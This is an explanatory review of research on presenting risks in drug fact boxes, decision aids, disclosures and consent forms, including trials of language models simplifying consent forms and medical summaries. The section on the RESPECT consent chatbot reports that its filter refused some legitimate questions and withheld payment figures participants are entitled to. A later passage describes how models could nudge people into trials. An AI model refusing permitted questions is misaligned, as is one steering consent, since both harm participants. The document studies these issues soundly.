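In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomized trials of the drug fact box, one of them on heartburn drugs. The drug names were made up but the data were real, according to Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine. The control group saw standard advertisements with the usual "brief summary" of the drug's risks. Asked which drug they would take for bothersome heartburn, 68% of those who had seen the boxes chose the better one, compared with 31% of the control group. In WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, the researchers took this as a sign that people can use numbers to make better decisions when the numbers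 are presented clearly.

The question was hypothetical, since nobody had to take the drug. The boxes also contained information that the advertisements lacked, so the trial couldn't separate the benefit of the table format from that of the extra facts. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, raised this problem with earlier research on fact boxes and designed an experiment to solve it.

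Researchers showed 2,305 UK adults the benefits and harms of either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people. Half saw a table, and half saw the same figures in prose. Everyone answered 12 questions with the information in front of them. Table readers got 79.6% right, compared with 69.7% for prose readers, and the gain was similar at every level of education. About six weeks later, without the information in front of them, table readers scored 29.8% and prose readers 27.7%.

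Table readers were better informed than prose readers but did not feel better informed. Both groups rated themselves at about 5.5 out of 7. The table did not change decisions at first either, with 63.4% of table readers and 61.3% of prose readers saying they would recommend the treatment to a relative. The gap was wider among people who returned for the second survey, at 65.4% and 58.5%, but in their planned test the researchers found no clear effect of format on how decisions changed over time.

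Brick and colleagues had expected no difference in decisions and did not regard either choice as correct. Both treatments had benefits and harms that people can reasonably weigh differently. The same would be true of the invented heartburn drugs if Drug B gave headaches to 40 people in every 100. The sleeping pill Lunesta is a real example. WNYC reports that its drug fact box shows that people who took the drug fell asleep 15 minutes sooner and slept 37 minutes longer than people who took a sugar pill. The box's designers say some people would find this worth taking a drug for and others would not.

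### Decision aids

Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes patient decision aids as pamphlets, videos or web pages that state the decision, explain the options with their benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters most to them. They support a conversation with a clinician and don't replace it.

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of decision aids in January 2024. The review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions.

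| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |

If 30 in every 100 patients would judge their risks accurately without a decision aid, the second row implies that about 58 would with one. If 30 in 100 would make choices that match their values without an aid, about 53 would with one. Cochrane rates the finding on values as less certain because only a small share of the trials measured it. It is the only one of the three findings that concerns decisions.

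In these trials, "usual care" could mean general information, a leaflet on another subject, or nothing at all. The averages therefore don't show how much better a decision aid is than a good plain-language leaflet on the same treatment. Stacey and colleagues found that consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used an aid during them, but were no longer than usual when patients used it beforehand.

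Decision aids can help people make choices that suit them better without changing how many choose each option. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 overview of earlier reviews, found that decision aids improved knowledge about cancer screening but did not significantly change how many people were screened. Suppose an aid leads 20 people who dislike the risk of false alarms to decide against screening, and 20 who most fear missing a cancer to decide in favor. Uptake stays the same, though all 40 have made a choice that suits them better. In the fund experiment, by contrast, lower loads were better for every short-term investor, so better choices should have shown up in the average.

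### What separates the successes from the failures

A plausible explanation is that a text changes choices when it makes the comparison the choice depends on, does so in numbers, and reaches people as they decide. Timing can't explain the differences between these experiments, because people nearly always saw the text while choosing or shortly before. The table below covers the other two conditions and a rival explanation, that a text works when it gives people information they would otherwise lack.

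| Case | Sets out the comparison | Gives numbers | Adds missing information | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary Prospectus | No | Yes | No | None found |
| Simplified privacy notices | No | No | Only against the blank screen | Little or none |
| Drug facts box, against advertisements | Yes | Yes | Yes | More people chose the better drug |
| Fact box, against the same facts in prose | Yes, as did the prose | Yes, as did the prose | No | None found at first |
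| Decision aids | Yes | Varies | Usually | More choices probably matched values |

The Summary Prospectus experiment shows that giving people the numbers when they choose is not enough. Participants had every fund's charges, but in separate documents, and had to work out for themselves what a load meant for a one-month investment. A single table of what each fund would cost in dollars after a month might have changed their choices, though the experiment didn't test one. A language model that only shortened each prospectus would still leave users to calculate and compare the costs. A user who asked it which of the four funds was cheapest to hold for a month might get that comparison, provided the model calculated it correctly. The experiment doesn't show how people choose after consulting a chatbot.

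The rival explanation fits the table about equally well. The drug facts box and the decision aids gave people facts that the control group often didn't have, while the Summary Prospectus repeated facts already in the longer document. The privacy experiment fits this explanation less well, because people who saw a notice revealed about as much as people who saw a blank screen. The notice contained new information, but people may not have read it, believed it or cared about it.

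A later experiment on privacy policies suggests that presentation can matter when people do care. In *Cognitive Economic Curves*, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to decide, 36 times each, whether to accept or reject a made-up app's policy. Each time, people saw a list of five practices to avoid, such as tracking the user's location. Accepting a policy with no more than two of them improved people's chance of an $8 prize, accepting one with more reduced it, and rejecting left it unchanged. Policies appeared in short separate lines or legalistic paragraphs, with or without ten irrelevant items, but the relevant facts stayed the same.

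Participants made more correct decisions with short lines than with legalistic paragraphs, and leaving out the irrelevant items helped even more. Irrelevant items made people reject more good policies, while wordy paragraphs made them accept more bad ones. The policies contained no numbers and added no missing information, so neither explanation in the table fits this case completely. But participants had a list of what to look for and a reason to look for it. Only 62% of them did better on the clearest policies than on the most cluttered ones by the researchers' main measure.

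The Behavioural Insights Team describes a laboratory study that supports the same conclusion, though its evidence is much weaker. Shoppers bought more often from websites marked as having medium or high privacy than from unmarked sites. The marks make shops easy to compare. But the study had only 48 participants in three groups, and the team urges caution. In another study the team cites, rewards as small as $5 often mattered more than differences in privacy policies when people ranked websites.

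Timing matters more outside the laboratory, where people must first notice a text. In a large online experiment cited in the same review, 9.4% of visitors to mock websites opened the terms and conditions when doing so was optional. Telling visitors that the terms would take less than five minutes to read raised the figure to 19.8%. When the site displayed the full terms by default, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them, though this figure is self-reported. People who open a text may still not act on it, and the review lists Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment as a case in which a timely warning did not change behavior.

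### The argument over mandated disclosure

Legislators often respond to a risky product by requiring the seller to disclose facts about it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that this rarely works. A disclosure helps only if lawmakers require the right facts, the seller presents them usefully, and people then read them, understand them and use them in a decision. The more disclosures people receive, the less time they have for each. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an estimate that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites they use.

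Simplification can make a notice easier to understand, but people must still open it and care about what it contains. In testimony to the US Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) said that simplification "has been tried for decades and failed," and advised lawmakers worried about data collection to look for solutions other than disclosure. If lawmakers wrongly believe that a clearer notice protects people, they may not restrict the practice it discloses.

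The main reply to the skeptics is that they generalize from badly designed disclosures and from subjects people have little reason to read about. The drug facts box changed which drug people said they would take, and decision aids have improved knowledge across a wide range of medical choices. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, co-written by Woloshin, gives the example of aducanumab. The drug's box shows that its two main trials together found no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and lists the rates of brain swelling and bleeding alongside. Woloshin leads the foundation that owns the box, but patients would clearly want to know these results, and simpler wording alone would not have told them.

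Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* objects to the demand that privacy statements be short. A full statement can be useful even if few customers read it, because regulators and journalists can check a company's conduct against it. The company can also give customers a short version without replacing the full one.

These replies show that simplification sometimes works, but they are less convincing against the objection that people don't read notices. Bucher and colleagues told participants which practices mattered, paid them to decide correctly, and made them scroll to the end of each policy. None of this happens when someone installs an app. The skeptics' case is strongest for routine agreements like these, where people already want the product and can't negotiate the terms.

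Regulators can also require evidence that people understand a disclosure. Bucher and colleagues report that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority makes financial firms test communications before sending them to ordinary customers, and that the test in its guidance is whether customers can understand them well enough to make effective decisions. New York and Florida instead require insurance policies to reach a minimum Flesch reading-ease score, which is closely related to the Flesch–Kincaid grade. In the experiment with the made-up apps, that score improved when the researchers replaced legalistic paragraphs with short lines. The ten irrelevant items did not affect the score, although they worsened people's decisions more than the legalistic paragraphs did.

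## Consent forms shortened or simplified

People need to understand a consent form as well as sign it, because it can commit them to surgery or to a trial that assigns their drug at random. They may lose little by ignoring an app's privacy notice.

Informed consent has four elements. Disclosure means telling people what matters to the choice, including the risks and alternatives. Understanding means they grasp what they have heard or read. Voluntariness means they are free to refuse, and capacity means they are mentally able to decide.

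A comprehension test measures only understanding, not disclosure, capacity or voluntariness. Reviewers can check disclosure by comparing the form with a list of required facts. Checking capacity requires assessing each patient. Researchers can ask patients whether they agreed freely, though people under pressure may not admit it. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, asked HIV patients who had just agreed to join a treatment trial whether they could have refused. About 86% said yes, so roughly one in seven did not say they had a choice.

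US rules address both disclosure and understanding. Tendler, Hong and colleagues (2024) write in *Academic and Private Partnership to Improve Informed Consent Forms* that the main purpose of a consent document is to help someone decide whether to join, which a list of isolated facts does not do. Since 2018 the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, has required consent forms to open with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information." This opening should help people see "why one might or might not want to participate," as the rule is quoted in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi and colleagues, 2025).

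In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft template for a two-page summary to accompany the full consent form. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) point out that the template is written at an eighth-grade level, while 54% of US adults read below a sixth-grade level. They add that people who receive a short summary tend to ignore the full form. If most people will read only the summary, it matters whether the summary alone gives them enough information to consent.

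### Three forms for the same trial

Emanuel and colleagues started with a 21-page consent form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. They made a 14-page version by cutting repetition, shortening sentences, replacing passive verbs, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. A health-literacy company then simplified the wording further, for example by changing "reimbursed" to "getting paid back." The researchers also adapted a three-page version from the FDA template, again using simple language, tables and timelines.

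The researchers randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one of the forms online and imagine they were patients deciding whether to join. They recruited extra people from minority groups and people who had not finished high school. Each page had a timer to encourage participants to read it. Participants then answered 14 comprehension questions without being able to look back at the form.

| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
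|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average share of questions right | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Correctly named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood random assignment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Wanted more about study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

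Readers of the 14-page form got about two more questions right than readers of the longer original, and 1.4 more than readers of the three-page form. The small difference between the original and the three-page form could easily be due to chance.

The two rewritten forms have almost the same reading grade, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of length. Cutting the simple form by about two-thirds lowered comprehension by 10 percentage points, even though readers answered from memory, which should have favored the form with less to remember. One likely reason is that people can't learn facts that a form omits or mentions only briefly. Choosing by readability score would have led to the wrong form, because the three-page version had the lowest reading grade.

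The comparison between the 21-page and 14-page forms is harder to interpret because the rewrite used simpler words, was 44% shorter, and had tables and timelines. Emanuel and colleagues did not test a plainly worded form of the original length, or a short form in the original style. Their trial therefore supports the changes as a whole, but does not show how much the wording contributed.

People's own ratings barely reflected these differences. Of those who read the original form, 93% felt well informed, but fewer than a third could name the drug's most common risk. Readers of the three-page form felt as well informed as readers of the 14-page form. More people asked for extra detail on study procedures after reading the shorter form (18 against 10), but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

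The participants were healthy, knew that researchers would test their comprehension, and could not ask staff questions. Real patients may be more motivated, more frightened or more hopeful about the treatment. The rewrite did not specifically help people from minority groups or those with less education, although it did not reduce their comprehension. Emanuel and colleagues predicted that the 14-page form would do best, but did not publicly register the prediction beforehand. They report that Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already adopted parts of that form's design in their standard forms.

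### Why a larger trial found no difference

Grady and colleagues tested consent forms on people who were actually deciding whether to join START, an international trial of whether people with HIV should begin treatment immediately or wait. The researchers randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821 words. Randomizing whole clinics kept staff from mixing up the two versions. Right after signing, 4,229 patients completed a survey.

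The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early, and the correct answer was a random method, like flipping a coin. Of patients given the standard form, 82.0% answered correctly, compared with 80.2% of those given the concise form. After adjusting for differences between clinics, the researchers estimated that the concise form was 0.75 percentage points better (95% confidence interval from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better). The concise form counted as non-inferior because this interval excluded a loss of more than 7.5 points, the limit they had set in advance.

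Both groups had a median score of 13 out of 16 on comprehension, 7 out of 8 on satisfaction and 4 out of 4 on voluntariness. The concise form's clearest advantage was that fewer patients found it too long (10.7% against 19.2%). About one in five patients in each group signed up without understanding that chance would decide their treatment.

This result conflicts less with the 2026 trial than it might seem, because START mainly tested brevity. Its concise form was 69% shorter than the standard one, but the reading grade fell only from 10.3 to 9.2. Grady and colleagues found it hard to simplify further because START's sponsors and ethics committees worried about omitting information. Like the comparison between the 21-page and three-page forms, START found that people learned about as much from a much shorter form as from a long one.

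Clinic staff also explained the study to START patients, which usually took an hour or more at about half the clinics. These explanations may have made up for a poor form. Patients at clinics that always mailed the form in advance were more likely to answer the main question correctly (86.0%, against 77.9% at other clinics). This comparison was not randomized, so those clinics may have been better at explaining the study in other ways.

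Smaller trials suggest that reading level matters more when the change is large. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, a review of consent research, describes two examples. In the first, people retained more from a shortened form at a grade 8.7 reading level than from a standard form at grade 12. In the second, comprehension was significantly higher with a sixth-grade form than with one at grade 16.

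Shortening consent forms alone has often not reduced understanding. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Krishnamurti and Argo let potential participants choose which information mattered most, then built a form around it. The new form was 86% shorter, and in a randomized study of 118 people with severe asthma, participants found it more engaging and understood it equally well. However, Grady and colleagues note that most earlier studies of modified forms found no significant improvement.

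### Forms written or rewritten by language models

A language model can quickly do the kind of rewriting that Emanuel and colleagues paid specialists to help with. Most researchers have asked experts, not patients, whether the rewritten forms keep the right facts.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the consent forms that seven South Korean hospitals used for removing part of the liver. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o to rewrite each form for a seventh-grade student while keeping all the essential information. The average form shrank from 1,487 words to 1,113, and the average sentence from 15 words to 9. Seven specialists in liver surgery then rated the forms without being told which were AI versions.

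The specialists' average score for the explanation of risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, and their overall impression fell from 2.21 to 1.71. These declines were not statistically significant in a simple before-and-after comparison, but both were significant in a model that allowed for differences between hospitals and raters. ChatGPT generally kept the list of possible complications but dropped details about them. For liver failure and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), it often removed information about how serious the problem could become and how doctors would manage it.

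Some of the drop may reflect taste, since the specialists called the new text overly simple and less professional but did not point to explicit omissions. The result also varied by hospital, and one hospital's form rose from a low overall score of 1.5 to 2.5. Oh and colleagues did not test patients, who might have learned more from a shorter list of risks than from a fuller account they couldn't follow.

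Shi and colleagues used the language model Mistral 8x22B to draft the key-information section that the Common Rule requires, based on the protocols (detailed research plans) of four studies. Eight of the paper's co-authors compared the drafts with the human-written versions and found no significant differences in accuracy or completeness. On an 18-item checklist, the AI drafts scored 90.6% for "understandability" and the human ones 67.2%.

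That score measures disclosure, not whether anyone understood the text. Its eight items cover whether a form states details such as the study's purpose, risks and costs. The team had also used the checklist to write the model's instructions, which gave the AI an advantage over human authors who had not worked from it. The widest gap, 100% against 0% for "actionability," came from a single item about whether the text explained how to give consent. The human-written versions did not explain this in their key-information sections.

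The AI drafts also left things out. One omitted the common discomforts of COVID-19 tests because the research protocol did not mention them. A person who knows what a nasal swab feels like can add that information, but a model told to rely only on the protocol will not. Another draft lacked some study procedures until the team told the model to summarize the procedures first and then extract the details.

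In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrote 33 Chinese counseling consent forms, mostly from university websites. The researchers instructed the models to add missing information and make the language clearer. Grok-4's versions averaged 40% more words than the originals, while GPT-5's were about the same length. Both models' versions had shorter sentences and better readability scores.

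Five experts scored the forms' content out of 100. The original forms averaged 45.3, GPT-5's versions 52.5 and Grok-4's 55.5. The new versions scored higher mostly because they gave more specifics on subjects such as confidentiality and complaints. They improved much less on practical steps, such as who does what and when, because the models had no access to each university's procedures.

Ten student volunteers also rated how strongly they agreed that each form was clear, trustworthy, friendly and so on, and the total rose from 19.0 to about 22 out of 30 for the new forms. The study called this total "reading comprehension," but the students did not take a comprehension test. Trustworthiness ratings rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5 for GPT-5's versions, although Luo and colleagues had not systematically checked whether the added content was factually or legally correct. A student could therefore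 trust a clearly worded promise of confidentiality that the university doesn't make.

| Study | AI system | Who judged the text | Readers tested? | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 7 liver specialists | No | Lost detail on the severity and management of complications |
| Shi and colleagues | Mistral 8x22B | 8 co-authors | No | Added how to consent; missed some procedures and discomforts |
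| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5 and Grok-4 | 5 experts and 10 student volunteers | No, ratings only | Added specifics without a systematic check of their accuracy |

Another system, *InformGen* (2025), drafts consent forms with human help. Its developers report near-perfect compliance with 18 rules based on FDA guidelines, up to 30% better than GPT-4o alone. But a compliant form can still be long, as the Bristol Myers Squibb form was at 21 pages when it met the requirements for a real trial.

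*Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (2025), a review of digital consent tools, found that board-certified professionals were generally more critical of ChatGPT's simplified forms than people without medical training. Professionals are better placed than lay readers to notice missing facts, but less well placed to notice confusing sentences. Neither group's opinion shows what a patient would know after reading the form.

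A broader review by Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, covers 33 studies published since 2020. By its count, only three were randomized trials. In one trial, patients who had AI assistance understood a procedure's risks significantly better than patients whose physician led the discussion. In another, on counseling before a vasectomy, providers rated their patients' understanding at 8.8 with AI and 6.7 without it, but these ratings were the providers' opinions rather than test results. Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all three randomized trials, partly because patients and staff knew who was using AI.

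The same review includes a study of GPT-3.5's answers to six questions about ear, nose and throat care. Asking the model to simplify its answers made them 43.6% more readable but lowered their quality by 11.6%. Leaflets from a British specialist organization did better on both measures.

### Chatbots that answer questions about a study

A chatbot can leave the approved consent form unchanged and help people with the parts they don't understand. It must also avoid steering their decision. If someone asks "Would you join if you were me?", a helpful-sounding reply could make their choice less voluntary, even if every fact in it were correct.

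Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, describe a chatbot built to handle this problem. It first filters out questions outside its scope, then searches a set of approved questions and answers about the study and bases its reply on what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation). The developers tested it with materials from a low-risk study of cognitive impairment, using 36 legitimate questions and 100 that it should refuse, including misleading questions and requests for ethically inappropriate advice.

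| System | Inappropriate questions refused | Legitimate questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 97% | 69% |
| RESPECT without the filter | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-4 given the consent document | 90% | 100% |

Adding the filter blocked three more inappropriate questions but left about six more legitimate ones unanswered. Someone who gets no reply about a blood test may ask a researcher, or may sign the consent form without knowing the answer. Giorgi and colleagues propose plotting refusals against useful answers at different filter settings, so a team can choose a balance between the two. They suggest that a team running a high-risk trial might accept more refusals than one running a low-risk trial.

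GPT-4 also gave more accurate answers in the tests, partly because it had the whole consent document to work from. Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers for accuracy, completeness and satisfaction, and most average ratings were above 4 out of 5. But the chatbot avoided giving exact payment figures even when asked, and participants are entitled to that information. The evaluation included no prospective participants, so it didn't measure whether the chatbot improved their understanding or affected their freedom to refuse.

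### Whether a friendlier form makes people more willing to join

A pleasant consent form might bring in more research volunteers, but enrollment figures alone don't show whether that is a good result. It would be good if those people would otherwise have given up on a long document or refused because they misunderstood it, but bad if a warm tone or a shorter list of risks persuaded people who still didn't know what they were agreeing to.

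In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, understanding improved, but willingness to join the imaginary study did not increase. Among readers of the original form, 29.1% said they were likely or very likely to join, compared with 18.7% for the 14-page form and 18.6% for the three-page form. The difference could be due to chance, and no one was deciding whether to join a real study. Still, if a form helps more people name a drug's main risk, some of them might reasonably decline. As with decision aids, a change in how many people agree does not show whether they chose well.

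By contrast, in a randomized study of real cancer patients considering a trial, 84% of those given a consent form of about 2,000 words signed it or said they were willing to, compared with 73% of those given a form of about 6,000 words. This was a secondary result, and the study did not meet its main goal. Mayo Clinic's *Consent Forms In Cancer Research* reports that among rural patients, 41 of 47 signed the short form and 30 of 42 signed the long one. Rural patients are often underrepresented in cancer trials, so a shorter form might make enrollment fairer. Signing rates alone don't show whether the additional people who signed understood as much as the others.

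START can't show whether the concise form attracted more volunteers, because Grady and colleagues surveyed only people who had already signed. Luo and colleagues cite US research that linked each extra grade of reading difficulty in a trial's consent form to about 16% participant attrition. But complicated trials tend to have complicated forms, and people may leave because of the extra visits and tests rather than the form's difficulty.

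*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, a Japanese study, measured both understanding and enrollment among people invited to join a long-term genetic study. The short form did at least reasonably well against the standard one on almost every outcome, including recall, voluntariness and consent rates. However, giving blood for genetic research carries fewer risks than taking an experimental drug, so a short form has less to leave out.

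Language models make it harder to monitor whether people are being nudged into trials, since a small change in a model's instructions can alter the tone of every conversation. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* summarizes a 2026 paper by Rudra and colleagues on how this nudging could happen. Their proposed safeguards include making neutrality the default, banning instructions that frame the conversation as recruitment, and having ethics committees document the prompts and outputs.

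A planned study at the University of California, Los Angeles, will compare an original consent form with an AI-simplified one, each as text and as a podcast. Veeva's trial listing, *ai driven consent simplification study*, showed that the study was not yet enrolling. A description on Syfrah, another listing site, includes the hope that better understanding will increase enrollment and keep more participants in studies.

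Researchers would need to record each person's decision alongside their test answers to tell whether that hope is justified. Suppose 100 people read an original form, 40 join, and 24 of those who join can name the main risk. Another 100 read a friendlier version, 50 join, and 25 of those can name it. Ten more people joined with the friendlier version, but only one more joined knowing the main risk.

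## Texts and research summaries simplified by language models

Researchers have mostly relied on experts to judge AI-written consent forms, but several teams have also tested simplified articles and research summaries on readers. Their results seem to conflict. AI versions did better than the original text in one trial, worse than human-written summaries in another, and about as well as them in two more.

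### Google's trial of 31 difficult texts

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these trials. The team, all from Google, used several versions of the company's Gemini model to build a system meant to simplify hard passages without losing information.

One model rewrote passages by following a written prompt. Another scored each rewrite's readability from 1 to 10. The researchers had tuned this scorer to match human judgments, because changes in Flesch–Kincaid grade matched those judgments poorly. A third model checked fidelity by splitting the original into single claims, looking for each one in the rewrite, and listing anything the rewrite added. It gave penalty points for errors, such as 1 for losing a specific detail, 2 for dropping a whole claim and 4 for adding something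 false.

Each prompt then received a score:

Score = average readability − (average penalty points ÷ 10)

Another Gemini model revised the prompt to raise this score, and the cycle repeated on 123 short practice texts. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had leveled off, and chose the final prompt from the best-performing prompts.

The formula gives readability a lot of weight. Each false statement lowers the score by only 0.4 points, so a rewrite could add two and still score higher overall if it gained one point for readability. The team set the penalties by its own judgment of how serious each error was. Someone building a similar system for drug leaflets might want much larger penalties.

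The researchers chose 31 passages from biomedical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. They report recruiting 4,563 adults, although their tables add up to 4,813, and they excluded anyone with a background in the subject they would be reading about. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups, which differed in whether people saw the original, the simplified version or both, and in whether the text stayed on screen during the questions. The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each passage, with five options each, before seeing the simplified versions.

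People who could look back at the text answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with the simplified version and 44.3% with the original, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain varied by subject.

| Subject | Gain from simplified text |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 14.6 points |
| Finance | 5.5 points |
| Aerospace and computing | 3.8 points |
| Law | 3.5 points |
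| All six subjects | 3.9 points |

Hiding the text during the questions lowered scores by up to about nine points, but the simplified version kept its advantage of about four.

Even with the simplified text in front of them, people got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone guessing at random among five options would get 20% right. After the rough correction for guessing used earlier for jurors' answers, readers appear to have known about 30% of the answers with the original text and 35% with the simplified one. Participants were taking a paid survey and, unlike patients reading their own records, had no particular reason to care about the passages. Guidroz and colleagues think this lowered scores in every group.

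The biggest gain on any question, 38 points, came from a passage about a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The AI version replaced "gas exchange is impaired" with "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly." It also explained words such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis," which lengthened the passage from 90 words to 115.

The same rewrite mistakenly describes the disease as "becoming more common." The original calls it "increasingly recognized," which means that doctors identify it more often. Readers could answer the question about the lungs correctly and still wrongly believe that more people are getting the disease.

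### Confidence in Google's trial

After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer on a five-point scale. Average confidence was 0.24 points higher with the simplified text, and they rated the task 0.33 points easier on a similar scale. Since they also got more answers right, some extra confidence was justified.

The averages can't show whether confidence rose too much. Measuring overconfidence requires both confidence and accuracy as percentages, and nobody knows what percentage a participant meant by "somewhat confident." If each step on the scale stood for 25 percentage points, confidence rose by 6 points, more than accuracy did. If each step stood for 10 points, confidence rose by 2.4 points, less than accuracy did. The averages also don't show whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, though an analysis of the individual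 ratings could.

The results by subject are more concerning. Confidence rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, the two subjects missing from the table above. If all six subjects count about equally toward the overall gain of 3.9 points, accuracy in those two must have fallen by an average of about two points, which could easily be chance. But people felt surer of their answers in subjects where the simplified text apparently hadn't helped them. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that increased confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

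### AI summaries against human ones

Many medical journals publish a plain language summary of each study alongside the technical abstract. Their editors need to know whether an AI summary would be as good as one written by a person. Google's trial did not test this because it included no human rewrites.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written summaries. They had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, one with no special goal, one each aiming for simplicity, informativeness, coherence and faithfulness, and one aiming for all four. They recruited 150 people without medical training through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For each summary, readers answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and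 results, without knowing who had written the summary.

All six GPT-4 versions scored as easier to read than the human summaries on three readability formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid. Readers rated the AI and human summaries about equally on almost every quality, including simplicity and faithfulness. But they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. When asked to write down what they remembered, they did about equally well with both.

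Guo and colleagues could not explain why the human summaries were better. Length may have contributed, since the human summaries were the shortest. GPT-4 also had only the abstract, while the human writers may have known the whole study. The prompts made little difference, and the summaries written to be simple were rated the least simple.

The data were noisy, as is common with paid online tasks. Of 1,346 complete responses, only 459 passed stricter checks on attention and completion time, though Guo and colleagues report that the overall pattern held in this smaller set. Self-described experts on a topic scored lowest on the questions, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence and less time spent on the task.

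Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared AI summaries with those that Cochrane publishes for its reviews of medical evidence. They gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of 18 recent reviews and left any errors in its summaries uncorrected. Thirteen assessors then rated the AI and published versions without knowing which was which. The median readability rating was 10 out of 10 for the ChatGPT summaries and 8 for the human ones. Assessors considered 64% of the ChatGPT summaries good enough to publish, compared with 36% of the human ones, although Cochrane had already published all of the human ones.

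None of the assessors took a comprehension test. Two of them co-wrote the study and belonged to a Cochrane editorial group. These two rated every summary, so they supplied half of all the ratings.

Published Cochrane summaries may also be fairly easy to improve on. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026) used 4,405 summaries published up to 2019, which experts had sorted by how clearly they stated a conclusion. The experts had placed 63% in categories that the team grouped as "unclear." Some of these were unclear for a good reason, because the review had found no suitable studies, but others gave no opinion or expressed one badly.

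*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of comprehension run from the University of Galway in Ireland. The researchers randomly assigned adults to read either three published, human-written Cochrane summaries or three AI-assisted summaries of the same reviews. The 453 people included in the analysis answered ten questions on each summary. Average scores were 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human-written ones.

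This was a non-inferiority trial, and the researchers decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points. That limit was generous because, with scores near 89%, a 10-point loss would almost double the share of wrong answers, from 11% to 21%. But the 95% confidence interval extended only about two points in either direction, so the AI-assisted summaries would have met a much stricter limit.

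The trial tested language models working with human editors. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), healthcare experts could revise each AI draft up to three times, and a patient or member of the public then reviewed it for clarity. Devane and colleagues report finding and correcting numerical errors during these checks, before the trial began. They did not measure how much time the AI drafts saved after accounting for the time spent checking them.

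The trial has two other limitations. Participants had to rate their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher, which excluded many of the people who most need plain language. The trial also covered only three Cochrane reviews. Its narrow confidence interval reflects variation among readers, so it gives little indication of how well the same process would work on another review.

Participants could not tell the AI-assisted summaries from the human-written ones. They attributed 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries to AI, but also 55.4% of the human-written ones. Trust was similar, averaging 3.98 out of 5 for the AI-assisted summaries and 3.91 for the human-written ones. The Galway group has since registered a trial of AI-assisted podcasts about Cochrane evidence, which ISRCTN describes in *Helping people understand health research*.

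In a trial at the university hospital in Split, Croatia, 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread read either Cochrane's official Croatian summaries or versions written by ChatGPT-4o. The summaries covered psychological support and exercise during treatment. The researchers found no significant overall difference in comprehension, trust, clarity, confidence in the decision or willingness to try what the summaries described.

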